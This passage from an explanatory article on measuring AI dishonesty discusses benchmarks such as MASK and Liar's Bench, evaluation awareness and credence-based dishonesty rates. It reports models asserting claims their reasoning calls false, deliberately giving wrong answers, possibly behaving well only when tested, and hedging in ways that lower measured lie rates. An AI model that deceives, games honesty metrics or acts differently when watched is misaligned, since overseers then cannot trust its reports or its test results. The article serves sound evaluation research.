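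Liar's Bench, a 2025 set of honest and deceptive model outputs, covers a wider range of behaviour. Smith and colleagues say it targets lying in the standard sense, but *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the benchmark's six scenarios as including strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths, which can be dishonest without being lies. Reporting results separately for each scenario would be useful, since a detector could be good at finding false statements but poor at finding misleading truths.

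Some scores that developers report under the heading of honesty don't depend on whether the model believes its answers. Anthropic places MASK next to AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions scored with the penalty for wrong answers described earlier, with the cut-off set at 0.5. Mythos 5.1's AA-Omniscience score of 0.57 reflects only how often it was right and how often it abstained.

### Why deception is hard to label

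All these benchmarks depend on a person or program deciding that a reply was a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that for deception this is often guesswork. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something, and compare it with simpler kinds found in animals. A stick insect deceives predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player, however, bluffs to influence what the other player believes.

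An observer has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes to tell the dog's case from the poker player's. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. An evaluator could similarly tell the museum assistant that the customer is standing in front of a notice saying "Closed on Mondays". An assistant that still says "Yes, it is open" is probably not tracking what the customer believes.

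A definition based on credence doesn't need to distinguish habit from planning, because the reply is insincere at a credence of 0.1 either way. But the two call for different responses. Ordinary testing and retraining can deal with a habit, whereas a system that plans its deceptions might behave well only during testing. Evaluators therefore shouldn't present a lie rate as a rate of strategic deception.

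Artificial scenarios are another problem. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see the system prompts from MASK in real use. Every model except Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may themselves have led the models to judge the prompts artificial. Still, one of Gemini's replies to a MASK prompt included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, even though nobody had asked whether the scenario was realistic. This suggests that it was writing fiction.

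A model that recognises a test could score higher or lower as a result. It may say false things it would never tell a real customer if it takes the scenario for a story, or be more honest than usual if it takes it for an honesty test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. MASK's scenarios are also staged, so the same doubt applies to a very good score on it.

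Sometimes the rest of a reply gives reason to doubt that a wrong answer is a lie. In an early version of one Liar's Bench scenario, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user. An evaluator who recorded only the letter would count the answer as a lie, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

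If a model writes in its reasoning that a claim is false and then asserts it, as Mythos 5.1 did, the evaluator has good evidence of insincerity. Smith and colleagues warn against relying on this alone, because a lie that the model never mentions in its reasoning would count as honest. They also consider the less ambitious goal of detecting statements the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. Examples of these are easier to produce, but the evaluator still has to establish what the model believed in that context and decide whether fiction counts as false.

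### One hundred assertions, several dishonesty rates

Even if the evaluator could label every assertion and measure every credence, the dishonesty rate would still depend on which account of dishonesty they used. Suppose assistant D makes 100 bare assertions about museums: 5 at a credence of 0.1, 10 at 0.4, 15 at 0.55, 30 at 0.8 and 40 at 0.97. The last column allows for a measurement error of 0.10 in either direction and gives two rates, one counting every unclear case as honest and the other counting them all as dishonest.

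| Credences that count as dishonest | Dishonesty rate | With a margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 5% | 0–5% |
| 0.25 or less (Carson) | 5% | 5% |
| Below 0.5 (Marsili) | 15% | 5–30% |
| Below 0.7 (Krauss, for a listener who moves from 0.5 to 0.9) | 30% | 30% |
| Below 0.95 (no outright belief) | 60% | 60–100% |

The rate varies by a factor of twelve, although the assistant has not changed. The rate at 0.7 is reliable, but the rates at 0.5 and 0.95 are less precise because many of D's credences lie close to those values, so small errors could move many assertions across the threshold.

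MASK's consistency check would change the figures again. If D gives neutral answers at rates that match its credences, about 62 of the 100 assertions would pass the check, and about 7 of those would count as lies, which is 7% of the whole set or 12% of those that remain. One or two of the 7 would be claims at 0.55 for which D happened to say "closed" three times in the neutral conversation. If D always gave its more likely answer, all 100 would pass and the lie rate would be 15%.

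A developer may use such a figure to decide whether to release a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, quotes a rule from xAI's 2025 framework that required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. Assistant D would meet that limit at a cut-off of 0.7 but fail it at 0.95. The commentary reports that the following week xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. By the time of Grok 4.5, xAI was using the rate to inform release decisions rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

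### How two systems can swap rank

Assistant E also makes 100 assertions, with 12 at a credence of 0.1, none at 0.4, 3 at 0.55, 10 at 0.8 and 75 at 0.97. It tells more outright lies than D but is nearly sure of most of its other assertions.

| Measure | D | E | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 5% | 12% | D |
| Below 0.5 | 15% | 12% | E |
| Below 0.7 | 30% | 15% | E |
| Below 0.95 | 60% | 25% | E |

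The ranking changes once the cut-off passes 0.4. A buyer who mainly fears deliberate falsehoods should prefer D, and one who wants plain statements to be reliable should prefer E. With a margin of 0.10, the comparison at 0.5 isn't settled, since D's rate could be from 5% to 30% and E's from 12% to 15%.

Weighting lies by how bad they are can reverse the ranking again. A simple weight in the spirit of Marsili's graded view is the system's credence that the claim is false minus its credence that it is true. A lie told at credence 0.1 in the claim then counts 0.8, and one told at 0.4 counts 0.2. D's 15 lies total 6.0 and E's 12 lies total 9.6, so D does better although it lies more often. If the weight is instead the expected damage to the Brier score of an undecided, trusting listener, D and E nearly tie, at 6.6 and 6.1.

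If one system had a lower rate at every cut-off, the choice of cut-off wouldn't affect the ranking. When the curves cross, as they do here, comparing the systems requires an argument for one account over another, which more data won't provide.

### A procedure for the evaluator

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps.

1. Fix the account before running the test. This means writing down the cut-off, the assumed listener if the account needs one, and the rules for role-play and missing beliefs. Otherwise a developer who has seen the results can pick any rate for D from 5% to 60% and find a respectable philosopher to support most of the choices.

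2. Record credences before applying pressure, as numbers. If the evaluator measures only afterwards, an assistant that keeps up its lie will seem to believe it. Three repeats are too few to give a number. With 20 independent answers, chance alone produces a typical error of 0.11 at a credence of 0.55, and about 80 are needed to halve it. The evaluator should then measure again with the scenario's documents in view and mark any item where the credence has moved. Without that second reading, an assistant that has sincerely changed its mind will count as a liar.

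3. Report the rate as a curve over cut-offs, with the chosen cut-off marked on it. A single figure is useless to a reader who holds a different account, and it hides crossings like the one between D and E. Averaging the curve over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. The average equals the share of its own claims that the system expects to be false, 24% for D and 16% for E, so it measures how uncertain the claims were and says little about lying.

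4. Weight by severity, and give the result next to the plain rate. Suppose retraining lowers D's credence in its ten claims at 0.4 to 0.1, and D goes on asserting them. Its rate at a cut-off of 0.5 stays at 15%, but the severity total doubles from 6 to 12. An evaluator who only counted lies would miss the change.

5. Keep errors apart from lies, by comparing statements with credences in one column and with the facts in another. If D is well calibrated, about 24 of its 100 claims will be false. About 14 of those are honest mistakes at a cut-off of 0.5, and four or five of its 15 lies will turn out to be true. A fact-checker would get both groups wrong, and would tend to rate a more knowledgeable system as more honest. xAI does keep the two apart for Grok 4.20, reporting its calibration error on hard exam questions separately from its dishonesty rate.

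6. Include hedged answers, scored by the size and direction of the gap between the confidence they express and the system's credence. MASK's judge treats a non-committal reply as having no clear value, so a model could lower its lie rate by saying "some people say it's open" about museums it knows to be closed. Suppose D also answers 20 questions with "It's probably open", eight of them at a credence of 0.1. Among bare assertions, 5% are at 0.1 or less, but among all 120 answers the figure is 11%.

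7. Report excluded items, with the number for each reason: no stable belief, evasion, unclear role-play or a broken reply. Leaving these out can make a confused system look honest. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, one altered version of the model QwQ had a low lie rate, but on 32% of the pressure prompts its reasoning never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. Even a careful report can leave a gap here. Anthropic gives its MASK result for 904 prompts from a public set of 1,000 and doesn't explain the difference. A lower and an upper bound make the effect visible. Under MASK's consistency check, D's rate is 7% if none of the excluded assertions were lies and 45% if all of them were.
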